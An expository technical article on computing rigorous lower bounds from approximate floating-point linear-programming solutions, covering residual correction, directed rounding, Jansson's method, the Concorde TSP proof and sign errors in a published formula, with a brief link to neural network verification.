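# Safe dual bounds from approximate floating-point linear-programming solutions, and their use in neural network verification

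## Why can a bound reported by a linear-programming solver be false?

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear function of many variables subject to linear constraints. LP solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits of every number. Along with a solution, a solver computes a lower bound, a value that should be no greater than the true minimum. Rounding errors can push the reported value slightly above that minimum, which makes the bound false. A safe dual bound is a lower bound proven valid despite all rounding and solver errors. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2002) showed in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* how to obtain one from a solver's approximate output with little computation, and developers of exact optimisation software have used the idea since.

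Neural network verifiers try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some set. They compute the same kind of lower bound, on the difference between the right answer's score and each wrong answer's. If these bounds are all positive, the network is guaranteed to be safe on that set, but a false bound makes the guarantee false too.

### Multipliers and weak duality

A small example is the problem of minimising x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 and 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, with both variables between 0 and 10. If we weight the first constraint by a multiplier of 0.4 and the second by a multiplier of 0.2, then add them, the left-hand sides sum to exactly x₁ + x₂ and the right-hand sides to 2.8. So x₁ + x₂ is at least 2.8 at every permitted point. No better bound exists, because x₁ + x₂ equals 2.8 at the permitted point x₁ = 1.6, x₂ = 1.2.

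The general problem is to

minimise cᵀx subject to b_lo ≤ Ax ≤ b_hi and l ≤ x ≤ u.

Each row of the matrix A is one constraint, with a lower and an upper limit, either of which may be infinite. The vectors l and u bound the variables themselves. Give the rows multipliers λ and the variable bounds multipliers μ, and call the pair dual feasible if Aᵀλ + μ = c, that is, if the weighted constraints add up to the objective exactly. Then every feasible x satisfies

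cᵀx = λᵀ(Ax) + μᵀx ≥ Σᵢ min(λᵢ b_lo,ᵢ, λᵢ b_hi,ᵢ) + Σⱼ min(μⱼ lⱼ, μⱼ uⱼ).

That line proves weak duality. The equality is dual feasibility, and the inequality holds term by term because each (Ax)ᵢ and each xⱼ lies between its limits. A multiplier that would be paired with an infinite limit must be zero or have the opposite sign, since otherwise the bound is −∞. Finding the multipliers that maximize the right-hand side is another LP, called the dual. Keil (2009) notes in *Rigorous Error Bounds for Finite Dimensional Linear Programming Problems* that the best dual value equals the primal minimum unless both problems are infeasible. So a solver that finds the optimum also finds, in principle, a proof that it is the optimum.

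The proof needs the equation Aᵀλ + μ = c to hold exactly, but a floating-point solution may satisfy it only approximately. Suppose that in the small example a solver returns 0.4001 and 0.2001 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. It then reports a bound of 4 × 0.4001 + 6 × 0.2001 = 2.801, which is above the true minimum. The weighted constraints prove only that 1.0004x₁ + 1.0003x₂ ≥ 2.801, which bounds a different objective. The difference between the two objectives' coefficients is the dual residual r = Aᵀλ − c, here (0.0004, 0.0003). In exact arithmetic μ cancels r, but in floating-point arithmetic a small error can remain. An error of ε in the equation for xⱼ can make the bound too high by as much as ε|xⱼ|. If ε = 10⁻⁶ and xⱼ can reach 10⁶, the bound can be too high by 1.

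### How one false bound loses a solution

An error in the sixth digit rarely matters for a stand-alone LP. It matters more in a mixed-integer program (MIP), an LP in which some variables must be integers, because the solver uses bounds to decide which parts of the search space to stop exploring.

Most MIP solvers use branch-and-bound. The solver drops the integrality conditions and solves the remaining LP, called the relaxation. If an integer variable comes out fractional, say at 3.4, the solver creates two subproblems, one with that variable at most 3 and one with it at least 4, and treats each in the same way. It also keeps the best integer solution found so far. When minimizing, if the LP bound of a subproblem is no better than that solution's value, the subproblem cannot contain a better solution, so the solver discards ("prunes") it without exploring it further. Suppose the best known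 solution has objective value 10 and a subproblem's relaxation has a true minimum of 9.5. If the reported bound is 10.01, the solver prunes the subproblem and never returns to it, so it loses any solution with value 9.7 that the subproblem contains.

A solver also discards a subproblem when its LP has no solution. The evidence is again a set of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, which combines the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, and rounding can invalidate it in the same way. In chip design, proving infeasibility may be the whole purpose of the computation. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cook, Koch, Steffy and colleagues, 2013) notes that showing that a particular MIP has no feasible solution can amount to verifying the chip.

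Hoen and Gleixner (2024) point out in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* that a branch-and-bound search is correct for any choice of branching variable and any order of processing the subproblems. Rounding errors that affect those choices can therefore only slow the search. Only the decision to stop searching a subproblem needs a proof.

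### Rounding and tolerances

A double-precision number has 53 binary digits. The result of an addition or multiplication usually needs more, so the processor rounds it to a nearby representable number, with a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³, about 10⁻¹⁶. This rounding makes ordinary laws of arithmetic fail. In Keil's example, adding 1, 2⁻⁵³ and 2⁻⁵³ from left to right gives exactly 1, because each tiny term is rounded away, but adding the two tiny terms first gives a result greater than 1. A solver performs millions of such operations, using the result of each in the next.

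Errors can enter even before the solver starts, because most decimals have no exact binary form. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark problem bell3binf. A subsystem of 118 conditions, 68 of them inequality rows, is infeasible with the decimals as written in the file. But 42 of its coefficients, including 1.0585, change slightly when converted to double precision. The infeasibility depends on an exact cancellation of the 66 continuous variables that have no finite bounds, and after conversion the cancellation fails in the last bits. The converted subsystem has a solution in exact arithmetic, with values up to 1.1 × 10²⁴. Anyone who wants a rigorous answer therefore has to specify whether it is about the problem in the file or the converted problem in memory.

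Because computed values almost never satisfy a constraint exactly, solvers allow for some slack. *MIP-DD* (2024), which describes a tool for tracking down bugs in MIP solvers, distinguishes a zero tolerance, below which a solver treats a number as zero, from a feasibility tolerance for violated constraints. D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner (2016), in *Towards an accurate solution of wireless network design problems*, give the exact test in SCIP, a widely used academic solver, and expect commercial solvers to do something similar. A point x\* satisfies the inequality αᵀx ≤ α₀ if

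(αᵀx\* − α₀) / max{|αᵀx\*|, |α₀|, 1} ≤ ε,

with ε typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. For numbers below one this permits an absolute violation of ε. For larger numbers the allowance grows in proportion: at ε = 10⁻⁶, a constraint with a right-hand side of a million may be off by about one.

In the wireless problems, each constraint requires a receiver's signal to exceed the interference by a margin. After the usual algebra, both the coefficients and the margin are far below 10⁻⁹. The allowance can then exceed the right-hand side, so the test, read literally, would accept a plan in which every transmitter is off. D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner also show that multiplying such a constraint by a large factor changes which points count as feasible, even though the two constraints are mathematically equivalent.

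Solvers apply tolerances to the dual equations as well. "Optimal" therefore means that the solution and the multipliers each satisfy their constraints within tolerance, and that the two objective values agree closely. Weak duality guarantees a bound only when the multipliers satisfy their constraints exactly, so the reported bound can be false.

### A small problem that defeated the solvers

One might suppose that trouble of this kind needs enormous problems or wildly scaled data. Neumaier and Shcherbina built an example, which appeared with the journal version of their work in 2004, that has 20 integer variables and no constraint coefficient larger than 17. Many of the leading solvers of the time failed on it. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs*, an entry in the model library of a commercial modelling system, preserves the instance. The task is to minimise −x₂₀ subject to

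7x₁ − x₂ ≥ 5,

−6xᵢ₋₁ + 7xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ ≥ 7·(−1)ⁱ for i = 2, …, 19,

−6x₁₈ − 17x₁₉ + 3x₂₀ ≥ −23,

where x₁ to x₁₃ lie between 0 and 10 and x₁₄ to x₂₀ between 0 and 10⁶. The only feasible point is (1, 2, 1, 2, …, 1, 2), with objective value −2. Anyone can check that it satisfies all twenty constraints, each with equality.

The problem is hard because a small deviation from that solution can grow roughly sixfold at each step along the chain. Let dᵢ be the amount by which xᵢ departs from the solution, and hold every constraint except the last at equality. Then dᵢ = d₁(6ⁱ − 1)/5, so d₂₀ is about 7 × 10¹⁴ times d₁. The last constraint reduces to 4d₁ ≥ 0. Once integrality is dropped, raising x₁ from 1 to about 1.0000000014 therefore lets x₂₀ rise from 2 to a million. The relaxation has a minimum of −1,000,000, whereas the true minimum is −2, yet the corresponding x₁ differs from 1 by far less than a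 tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Any reduction of x₁ below 1 makes the system infeasible. The solver has to distinguish these cases, but its tolerances are too coarse.

The large variable bounds cause much of the error. GAMS recommends tight upper bounds as the practical remedy. Replacing 10⁶ with 10 raises the relaxation's minimum to −10.

The effect also occurs outside constructed examples. In 2009, a user of the free solver GLPK reported that it had missed an optimum. Tightening the feasible region had lowered the reported minimum, which is impossible in exact arithmetic because extra constraints cannot lower a minimum. Makhorin (2009), GLPK's maintainer, attributed the error to large constraint coefficients and referred the user to Neumaier and Shcherbina. Switching on cutting planes (additional inequalities that every integer solution satisfies) happened to give the correct answer.

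### How often it happens

Hoen and Gleixner ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver on 57 problems that are easy for it and 50 that earlier researchers had picked for their difficult numerics. They used exact arithmetic to check the decision at every leaf, meaning every subproblem where the search stopped. On the easy set, 40 of almost 20 million decisions were wrong. On the difficult set, about 0.005% were wrong, but these errors occurred in half of the problems.

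Even when wrong decisions are rare, one at a single leaf can make the final result false. On a problem abbreviated as AIM-200, SCIP processed 7,414 leaves and wrongly declared one of them infeasible. It then reported that the whole problem had no solution, when the true optimum is 200. On another problem, VPM2, SCIP made 39 wrong decisions among 688,018 leaves but still returned the right optimum, because the parts it had discarded contained no better solution. The user cannot tell from the solver's output whether wrong decisions have changed the result.

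A stricter tolerance does not fully solve the problem. When Hoen and Gleixner tightened SCIP's tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, many of the falsely accepted solutions disappeared, but some remained. The search trees also grew considerably, which created more leaves where errors could occur.

Pure LPs are also at risk. Keil cites a study in which Ordóñez and Freund examined the Netlib collection, a standard set of LP test problems, many of them from industry. They found that 71% of the problems were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can leave the problem without a solution or without a finite minimum. After preprocessing, 19% were still ill-posed. A solver may still answer an ill-posed problem correctly, but the usual argument that small errors have small effects does not apply.

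### Arithmetic that errs on a known side

Exact fractions would remove the rounding errors, but computing with them is too slow for most problems of interest. A faster option is to always round downwards, which keeps a lower bound valid. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose the rounding direction.

Directed rounding prevents a computed lower bound from exceeding the exact value. For example, a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits might compute 1.25 × 2.31 as part of a lower bound. The exact product is 2.8875. Rounding to nearest gives 2.89, which is too high to be a valid lower bound. Rounding down gives 2.88, which is valid and less than 0.01 below the exact product.

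A longer calculation needs care because subtracting an underestimate produces an overestimate. Interval arithmetic handles this by keeping a guaranteed lower bound and a guaranteed upper bound on the true value of every quantity. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower bounds and rounds down, then adds the upper bounds and rounds up. Multiplication is similar but must account for signs. For example, 3 × (1/3) − 1 is zero, but ordinary arithmetic on the same three-digit machine rounds 1/3 to 0.333, multiplies to get 0.999, and returns −0.001 with no indication of the error. Interval arithmetic encloses 1/3 in [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which becomes [0.999, 1.01] because the machine must round the upper bound up to three digits. Subtracting 1 gives [−0.001, 0.01].

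The result is guaranteed to contain the true value, but it is wider than the original error would suggest. This widening accumulates, so a solver that ran entirely on intervals could easily end with enclosures too wide to use. Neumaier and Shcherbina avoid this by running an unmodified solver in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They use rigorous arithmetic only before and after the solve, to enclose the dual residual and loosen the bound by the residual's worst possible effect.

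## How does correcting the dual residual produce a rigorous bound?

Rearranging the definition of the dual residual, r = Aᵀλ − c, gives c = Aᵀλ − r, so every vector x satisfies

cᵀx = λᵀ(Ax) − rᵀx.

As in the proof of weak duality, giving every term the least favourable value within its limits yields, for every feasible x,

cᵀx ≥ Σᵢ min(λᵢ b_lo,ᵢ, λᵢ b_hi,ᵢ) − Σⱼ max(rⱼ lⱼ, rⱼ uⱼ).

The right-hand side is the safe dual bound that Neumaier and Shcherbina proposed. The derivation works for any λ, so the multipliers need not be optimal, nearly dual feasible, or produced by an LP solver. Bad multipliers give a weak but valid bound.

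In the earlier example with a minimum of 2.8 and a false bound of 2.801, the residual was (0.0004, 0.0003) and both variables had an upper bound of 10. The correction is therefore 0.004 + 0.003 = 0.007, and subtracting it from 2.801 gives a safe bound of 2.794.

In dual terms, the method replaces the solver's multipliers μ for the variable bounds with μ = −r, so the equation Aᵀλ + μ = c holds by definition. This is possible because a bound on xⱼ involves no other variable, so changing its multiplier corrects one dual equation without affecting the others. Steffy and Wolter call this repair primal-bound-shift in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, and later papers on exact solvers shorten the name to bound shift.

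An entry in r can be large even when the solver has made no error. Consider minimising x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, with both variables between 0 and 10. The optimal multiplier is 1, which gives r = (0, −1). The −1 appears because x₂ is at its lower limit of 0 in the optimal solution, and the constraint accounts for only 1 of its objective coefficient of 2. The formula pairs a negative residual with the lower limit, so it subtracts −1 × 0 = 0, and the bound equals the exact minimum of 1. Only the part of r that the correct variable-bound multipliers would not cancel comes from solver error.

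### The algorithm

Many constraints have only one finite limit, and a multiplier whose sign pairs it with the missing limit makes the whole bound −∞. Solvers do return such multipliers, for example −10⁻¹² where the exact value is 0 and the row has no upper limit. The program can always set them to zero, since the identity holds for every λ, but it must do so before computing r, because the change affects r. An equation has equal lower and upper limits, so its multiplier may have either sign.

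The program must still account for rounding when it computes the residual and the sums. Rounding does not affect λ itself, because the multipliers are whatever digits the solver returned and do not have to be close to any "true" value. The complete procedure is as follows.

1. Solve the LP with any floating-point solver and keep only the row multipliers λ.
2. Set λᵢ to zero wherever its sign would pair it with an infinite limit.
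3. Compute Aᵀλ − c twice, once rounding every operation down and once rounding every operation up. The two results, r_lo and r_hi, enclose the exact residual.
4. Add up min(λᵢ b_lo,ᵢ, λᵢ b_hi,ᵢ) over the rows, rounding down.
5. For each variable, take the largest of the four products of r_lo,ⱼ or r_hi,ⱼ with lⱼ or uⱼ. Add these up, rounding up.
6. Subtract the second sum from the first, rounding down.

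Step 5 needs four products because the largest value of rⱼxⱼ, when each factor ranges over an interval, always occurs at a pair of endpoints. A library for interval arithmetic does steps 3 to 6 automatically if the programmer writes

inf(λᵀ[b_lo, b_hi] − [r_lo, r_hi]ᵀ[l, u]),

where inf means the lower end of the resulting interval.

The procedure is simpler when every constraint is an equation Ax = b and every variable is at least 0. The bound is then λᵀb − Σⱼ max(rⱼ, 0) uⱼ. Negative residuals add nothing to the sum, so the program needs only the upper estimate r_hi.

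Step 3 takes most of the computation. It computes one sparse matrix–vector product twice, once per rounding direction, multiplying each non-zero coefficient of A by one multiplier. The other steps take a few operations per row and per variable. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) calls the method very fast because it relies only on directed rounding and interval arithmetic. Christian Jansson published a more general bound in 2004, which also covers some problems whose variables lack finite bounds. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, notes that when all the variables have finite bounds, Jansson's bound coincides with Neumaier and Shcherbina's and takes on the order of n² operations.

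### A two-variable example

The effect of the variable box is clear in a problem with one constraint. The problem is to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, with both variables between 0 and U. The minimum and the exact multiplier are both 1/3. Suppose the solver returns λ = 0.3334.

The uncorrected bound is 0.3334 × 1 = 0.3334, which is false because it exceeds 1/3. Each component of the residual is 3 × 0.3334 − 1 = 0.0002. Since both variables can be as large as U, the correction is 2 × 0.0002 × U, and the safe bound is 0.3334 − 0.0004U.

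| Upper limit U | Correction | Safe dual bound | Bound loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.3330 | about 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.3294 | about 0.004 |
| 10⁶ | 400 | about −399.67 | about 400 |
| none | ∞ | −∞ | ∞ |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two are useless because they are below 0. The sum of x₁ and x₂ is trivially at least 0, since neither variable can be negative. The corrected bound falls below 0 when U exceeds 833.5. A program can prevent this by also evaluating the formula at λ = 0, which gives 0 here, and keeping the larger result.

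The direction of the solver's error matters as much as its size. If the solver had returned 0.3333, each residual component would be −0.0001. The formula would multiply it by the lower limit, 0, and the safe bound would be 0.3333 for every U, including U = ∞. An infinite upper limit therefore makes the bound infinite only where the residual is positive. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* reports that the correction worked on a benchmark problem, khb05250, although some variables had no finite bounds, because it never needed the missing bounds. This is not guaranteed in general, and other methods exist for variables without bounds.

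### How large is the correction?

Steffy and Wolter give an exact answer. They compare the safe bound with the value that the solver's approximate dual solution would have if a program evaluated it exactly. In the notation used here, let δ = Aᵀλ + μ − c be the error left in the dual equations after the solver's own variable-bound multipliers μ have done their part. Then the safe bound is lower than the solver's value by

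Σⱼ (uⱼ max(δⱼ, 0) − lⱼ max(−δⱼ, 0)).

Each term is the largest value that δⱼxⱼ can take when xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Steffy and Wolter state the result for a maximisation problem, where the bound moves up instead of down. Hoen and Gleixner write the same repair for minimisation. They raise the multiplier of the variable's lower bound when the leftover error has one sign, and the multiplier of its upper bound when it has the other.

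If the components of δ are at most ε in absolute value and the variables are at most M in absolute value, the correction for n variables is at most nεM. For 10,000 variables between 0 and 1 and errors of at most 10⁻⁹, the correction is at most 10⁻⁵, which hardly matters unless two bounds are nearly equal. If the variables can reach 10⁶, the same errors could make the correction as large as 10.

This is how far the bound falls below the solver's value, which can differ from how far it falls below the true minimum. If the solver's value lies above the true minimum, as 0.3334 did, part of the correction only removes that excess. If the solver stopped early, its value may lie well below the minimum. Residual correction cannot recover that difference, because it changes the row multipliers only by setting some of them to zero.

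Steffy and Wolter's version keeps the solver's variable-bound multipliers and adds to them. The *Hybrid Branch-and-Bound* version recomputes them from λ, as in the algorithm above. Recomputing never gives a weaker bound, and it can give a stronger one when the solver has assigned positive multipliers to both the lower and the upper bound of one variable. These multipliers partly cancel in the dual equation, but the part that cancels still worsens the dual objective in proportion to the difference between the two limits.

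### Earlier use in a travelling-salesman code

The repair is older than the general formula. Steffy and Wolter and *Hybrid Branch-and-Bound* both credit its use in Concorde, a program for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Concorde's LP has one variable xₑ for every pair of cities, equal to 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. Every variable therefore lies between 0 and 1, which is about the best case for this method because the correction is just the sum of the positive residuals.

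*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a correction that first raises any negative multiplier of an inequality to zero. Then, for each pair of cities whose dual constraint fails, it increases the multiplier of xₑ ≤ 1 until the constraint holds. Those multipliers have coefficient −1 in the dual objective, so small increases lower the bound only slightly.

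Concorde also avoids rounding errors when computing the residuals. It stores the multipliers as fixed-point numbers, with 32 binary digits before the point and 32 after it. Distances and constraint coefficients are whole numbers in these problems, so the program can compute the residuals by addition and subtraction. Both operations are exact in fixed-point arithmetic unless a number overflows the 64 digits, and the program checks for that.

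The resulting proof covers about 3.7 billion variables. At the root of the search tree, the safe bound on the tour length is 142,381,678.19, and the best known tour has length 142,382,641. Branching closes this gap, and the checking program confirms that every leaf has a safe bound above 142,382,640. Tour lengths are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than the best known one. The checker is 6,646 lines of C and contains no LP solver. The original search took more than 136 years of processor time, but the proof is valid even if the LP software used in that search has errors.

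### Proving that a problem has no solution

The same calculation turns an approximate Farkas vector into a proof of infeasibility. Set c = 0, so that r = Aᵀλ. The identity then reads

0 = λᵀ(Ax) − rᵀx

for every x. If a program evaluates the safe bound with these values and gets a positive number, any feasible x would have to satisfy 0 ≥ that number. So no feasible x exists.

For example, adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.25 makes the two-variable problem infeasible, because the original constraint requires x₁ + x₂ to be at least 1/3. A solver might return the vector (0.3334, −1), whose second multiplier is negative, as it should be for a constraint with only an upper limit. The weighted limits give 0.3334 − 0.25 = 0.0834. Both components of the residual are again 0.0002, so the safe value is 0.0834 − 0.0004U. With U = 100 it is 0.0434, which is positive and therefore proves infeasibility.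 With U = 1,000 it is −0.3166, which is inconclusive, so proving infeasibility would require better multipliers or an exact method.

This failure only wastes time, because the solver keeps working on a subproblem that it could have discarded. In Hoen and Gleixner's check of SCIP's search trees, floating-point tests, including this correction, were enough to confirm 93.76% of the decisions on their easy problems and 99.69% on the numerically difficult ones. They needed exact fractions for the remaining leaves.

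*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) also uses a Farkas vector to build a new constraint that the solver can apply outside the subproblem the vector came from. The solver starts from the trivial inequality 0 ≤ 0, sets slightly negative multipliers to zero, and adds the weighted constraints, all of the form aᵀx ≤ b, one at a time. It rounds the right-hand side up at each addition. It rounds a variable's coefficient down if the variable cannot be negative and up if the variable cannot be positive. Each rounding weakens the inequality, so the result remains true for every solution of the original problem, even though the vector came from an ordinary floating-point solve.

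### What has to be right

A safe dual bound depends on the problem data, the variable box and the arithmetic in steps 2 to 6, not on the solver's pivoting, matrix factorisations, tolerances or claim to have found an optimum.

Converting the problem data to binary can change them. To account for this, the program can enclose each affected coefficient in a narrow interval and carry the interval through the calculation. The *Hybrid Branch-and-Bound* solver instead builds a second problem with floating-point coefficients whose feasible region contains the original one. A lower bound for the larger region is also valid for the smaller. For example, if the variables in a constraint aᵀx ≥ b are non-negative, rounding the coefficients up and the right-hand side down produces such a region.

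The constraints also have to hold for the problem the user cares about. Checking this took up nearly all the verification time in the 85,900-city proof. Concorde had added thousands of inequalities that every tour is supposed to satisfy, and 826 of them fitted no known pattern and had no shortcut for verifying them. Verifying those 826 took 568.5 hours, while checking the lower bounds at all the leaves took 69.9 seconds.

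The variable box has to contain every solution that matters. Sometimes the box is given in the problem statement, as with Concorde's limits of 0 and 1. Otherwise a program has to derive it, for example by concluding from 40x₄ ≤ 100,000 and x₄ ≥ 0 that x₄ lies between 0 and 2,500. This derivation also needs directed rounding, with upper limits rounded up and lower limits rounded down. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the first SCIP release with an exact solving mode, which keeps each bound both as an exact fraction and as a floating-point number rounded outwards.

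The remaining arithmetic is only a few lines long, but the version that Neumaier and Shcherbina published in 2004 had the signs wrong.

### Sign errors in the published formulas

*A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, identifies two sign errors in the article. When a constraint has two limits, the method combines the non-negative multipliers y for the lower limit and z for the upper limit into λ = y − z, but the article has λ ≈ z − y in one place. Its pseudocode for directed rounding also computes the residual as Aᵀλ + c instead of Aᵀλ − c.

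With the plus sign, the calculation still produces a rigorous lower bound, but for the wrong objective. This follows from the same algebra as before, because

λᵀ(Ax) − (Aᵀλ + c)ᵀx = −cᵀx.

The pseudocode therefore bounds −cᵀx. Each mistake also makes the other harder to notice. If λ has the reversed sign, Aᵀλ + c is as small as the correct residual would be, so a programmer who inspects the residual sees nothing unusual. Guilbeau and colleagues calculate that, rounding aside, the faulty and correct results differ by |λᵀ(b_lo + b_hi)|, so a test problem whose limits are symmetric around zero would not reveal the error.

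They demonstrate it on a small portfolio problem with four variables and six two-sided constraints:

minimise 10x₁ + 3.5x₂ + 4x₃ + 3.2x₄

subject to 0 ≤ 100x₁ + 50x₂ + 80x₃ + 40x₄ ≤ 200,000,

18,000 ≤ 12x₁ + 4x₂ + 4.8x₃ + 4x₄ ≤ 36,000,

and each of 100x₁, 50x₂, 80x₃ and 40x₄ between 0 and 100,000.

They took the multipliers from MATLAB's standard LP solver and computed the bound both ways. They then repeated the test with the objective negated.

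| Problem | Exact optimum | Bound from the faulty scheme | Bound from the corrected scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 14,666.67 | −30,333.34 | 14,526.39 |
| Objective negated | −18,000 | −3,022.57 | −18,962.81 |

The faulty bound for the original problem, −30,333.34, is valid but far too low to be useful. For the negated problem, the faulty bound of −3,022.57 is too high by almost 15,000, easily enough to make a branch-and-bound solver discard the optimum. Each number would be a valid lower bound for the opposite objective, since −30,333.34 is below −18,000 and −3,022.57 is below 14,666.67.

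The corrected bounds are valid, but they differ from the optimum by about 1% and 5%, which is more than one would expect. The constraints limit the four variables to 1,000, 2,000, 1,250 and 2,500. With those limits, a loss of 140 on the original problem would require residuals averaging about 0.02, and a solver's tolerance is normally far smaller. Either the multipliers were some way from optimal or the correction used much wider limits, but the review does not specify which.

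No one reported these mistakes for years. Guilbeau and colleagues list more than thirty works that cite the 2004 article, none of which mentioned the problem. They found it only because their global optimisation package, GlobSol, produced contradictory results, and they had to rule out other causes first.

They advise skipping the hand-written rounding scheme and evaluating the interval expression directly. Interval libraries are now easy to obtain, and a single formula leaves fewer places for a wrong sign. The interval expression also gives tighter bounds, because the published scheme multiplies the largest possible size of each residual by the largest possible size of the variable and ignores their signs. In the two-variable example with λ = 0.3333 and U = 10⁶, the interval expression gives a bound of 0.3333. The rounding scheme, even with its signs corrected, subtracts 2 × 0.0001 × 10⁶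 and gives about −199.67.

Guilbeau and colleagues also warn that LP packages use different sign conventions for the multipliers they return. The correct formula gives a valid bound for every λ, so multipliers with the wrong sign only weaken the bound, whereas a sign error in the formula itself can make the bound invalid. If a package returned −0.3334 in the two-variable example, step 2 would set it to zero, and the bound would be 0.

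### Bounds that are not part of the problem

Neumaier and Shcherbina assume that rigorous bounds on the variables are available, even for LPs that do not list any. If a user supplies a plausible range that the constraints do not imply, the resulting dual bound holds only for solutions inside that range.

Consider minimising −x subject to x ≤ 100, where the constraint is an ordinary row of A. The minimum is −100. Suppose the solver returns a multiplier of −0.999, which leaves a residual of 0.001, and the user assumes without proof that x lies between 0 and 10. The formula gives −99.9 − 0.001 × 10 = −99.91, which is above the true minimum and so is not a valid lower bound. With the correct upper limit of 100, it gives −100. The invalid bound is only 0.09 too high because the multiplier was nearly right, and the error shrinks as the multiplier improves, so the mistake is hardest to notice when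 the solver is working well. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend adding any such range to the problem as explicit constraints, so that the LP and the bound refer to the same set of solutions.

### Checking the arithmetic separately

Careful programming reduces the risk of errors like these, and an independent check can catch the ones that remain. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* notes that proving an algorithm correct does not rule out bugs in its implementation, and that programs as complex as SCIP cannot currently be formally verified. SCIP can therefore write a certificate of its search in the VIPR format. For each bound derived from an LP, the certificate lists the constraints and their multipliers. A separate program adds up the weighted constraints and checks whether they imply the claimed bound, which they would not if the solver's code had a sign error.

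Such a checker is much smaller than a solver, and one version has a formal proof of correctness. However, SCIP simplifies the problem before the search by removing redundant constraints and tightening bounds, and the VIPR format cannot yet express those steps. The certificate therefore proves the lower bound for the simplified problem. For the original problem, SCIP certifies only that the solution it found is feasible and has the stated value.

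## What can be done when variables lack finite bounds?

Residual correction fails when a variable without an upper bound has a positive residual, or one without a lower bound has a negative residual, because the correction is infinite. Missing bounds are common. Steffy and Wolter found them in 31 of 59 mixed-integer test problems, and in *Lurupa*, Keil (2005) counted 86 such problems among 89 LPs from the Netlib collection. A program can sometimes derive a missing bound from the constraints, but not if the feasible region is unbounded in that direction.

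The alternative is to change the multipliers until the bound no longer depends on the missing limits. Jansson's method perturbs the LP and solves it again to get residuals whose signs make those limits unnecessary. Project-and-shift uses exact rational arithmetic to make the residuals exactly zero.

### Which residuals are harmless

For each variable, the safe-bound formula subtracts the largest value of rⱼxⱼ for xⱼ between lⱼ and uⱼ. This value is finite under the following conditions.

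| Finite limits of xⱼ | Condition on rⱼ | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| both | none | max(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ) |
| lower only | rⱼ ≤ 0 | rⱼlⱼ |
| upper only | rⱼ ≥ 0 | rⱼuⱼ |
| neither (a "free" variable) | rⱼ = 0 | 0 |

Jansson's theorem, published in *Rigorous lower and upper bounds in linear programming* (2004), uses these conditions. If every positive row multiplier λᵢ has a finite b_lo,ᵢ, every negative one has a finite b_hi,ᵢ, and every residual meets its condition in the table, then Σᵢ min(λᵢ b_lo,ᵢ, λᵢ b_hi,ᵢ) minus the amounts in the last column is a finite lower bound on the minimum. The bound equals the minimum when the multipliers are exactly optimal and the arithmetic is exact.

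A program can check the inequalities with directed rounding, but the equation for a free variable is harder. Consider minimising x subject to 3x ≥ 1, where x is free. Only λ = 1/3 gives a zero residual, and no floating-point number equals 1/3. The theorem therefore allows a box of multiplier vectors in place of a single vector. The box must contain some vector that satisfies all the free variables' equations exactly, and every vector in the box must meet the other conditions. The smallest value of the formula over the box is a valid bound because the exact vector gives a valid bound at least that large. The program doesn't need to compute the exact vector. In the example, the box [0.3333, 0.3334] contains 1/3, so 0.3333 is a valid bound.

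There are usually more multipliers than free variables. Fixing the surplus multipliers at the solver's values leaves a square system of equations for the others. An interval linear solver then computes a box that provably contains the system's exact solution. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of equations, so this step can be slow in a model with many free variables.

### Perturbing the costs and solving again

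If a variable has only a lower limit and lies above it in the optimal solution, its exact residual is zero. The slightest solver error can then give the residual the wrong sign. Jansson's remedy is to have the solver aim slightly to the safe side of zero:

1. Choose a small tⱼ > 0 for every variable with exactly one finite limit.
2. Solve the LP with cost cⱼ − tⱼ where the upper limit is missing and cⱼ + tⱼ where the lower limit is missing.
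3. Set to zero any row multiplier whose sign pairs it with an infinite limit.
4. If there are free variables, enclose the exact solution of their equations in a box.
5. Compute the residuals for the original costs with interval arithmetic. If all the signs are right, evaluate the bound and stop. Otherwise, increase the perturbations and return to step 2.

If the solver finds no solution to the perturbed problem in step 2, the program tries again with smaller perturbations.

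For a variable without an upper limit, exact multipliers for the perturbed LP would satisfy (Aᵀλ)ⱼ ≤ cⱼ − tⱼ. The residual for the original cost would then be at most −tⱼ, which leaves a margin of tⱼ for solver errors.

The two-variable example minimised x₁ + x₂ subject to 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1. If both variables are at least 0 but have no upper limits, the solver's multiplier of 0.3334 is about 0.00007 too high, so residual correction gives a bound of −∞. With t = 0.0001, the exact multiplier for the perturbed problem is 0.3333. If the solver makes the same error, it returns 0.33337, and the residuals of 0.00011 still have the wrong sign. With t = 0.001, it returns 0.33307 and the residuals are −0.00079. The safe bound is then 0.33307, about 0.00026 below the true minimum.

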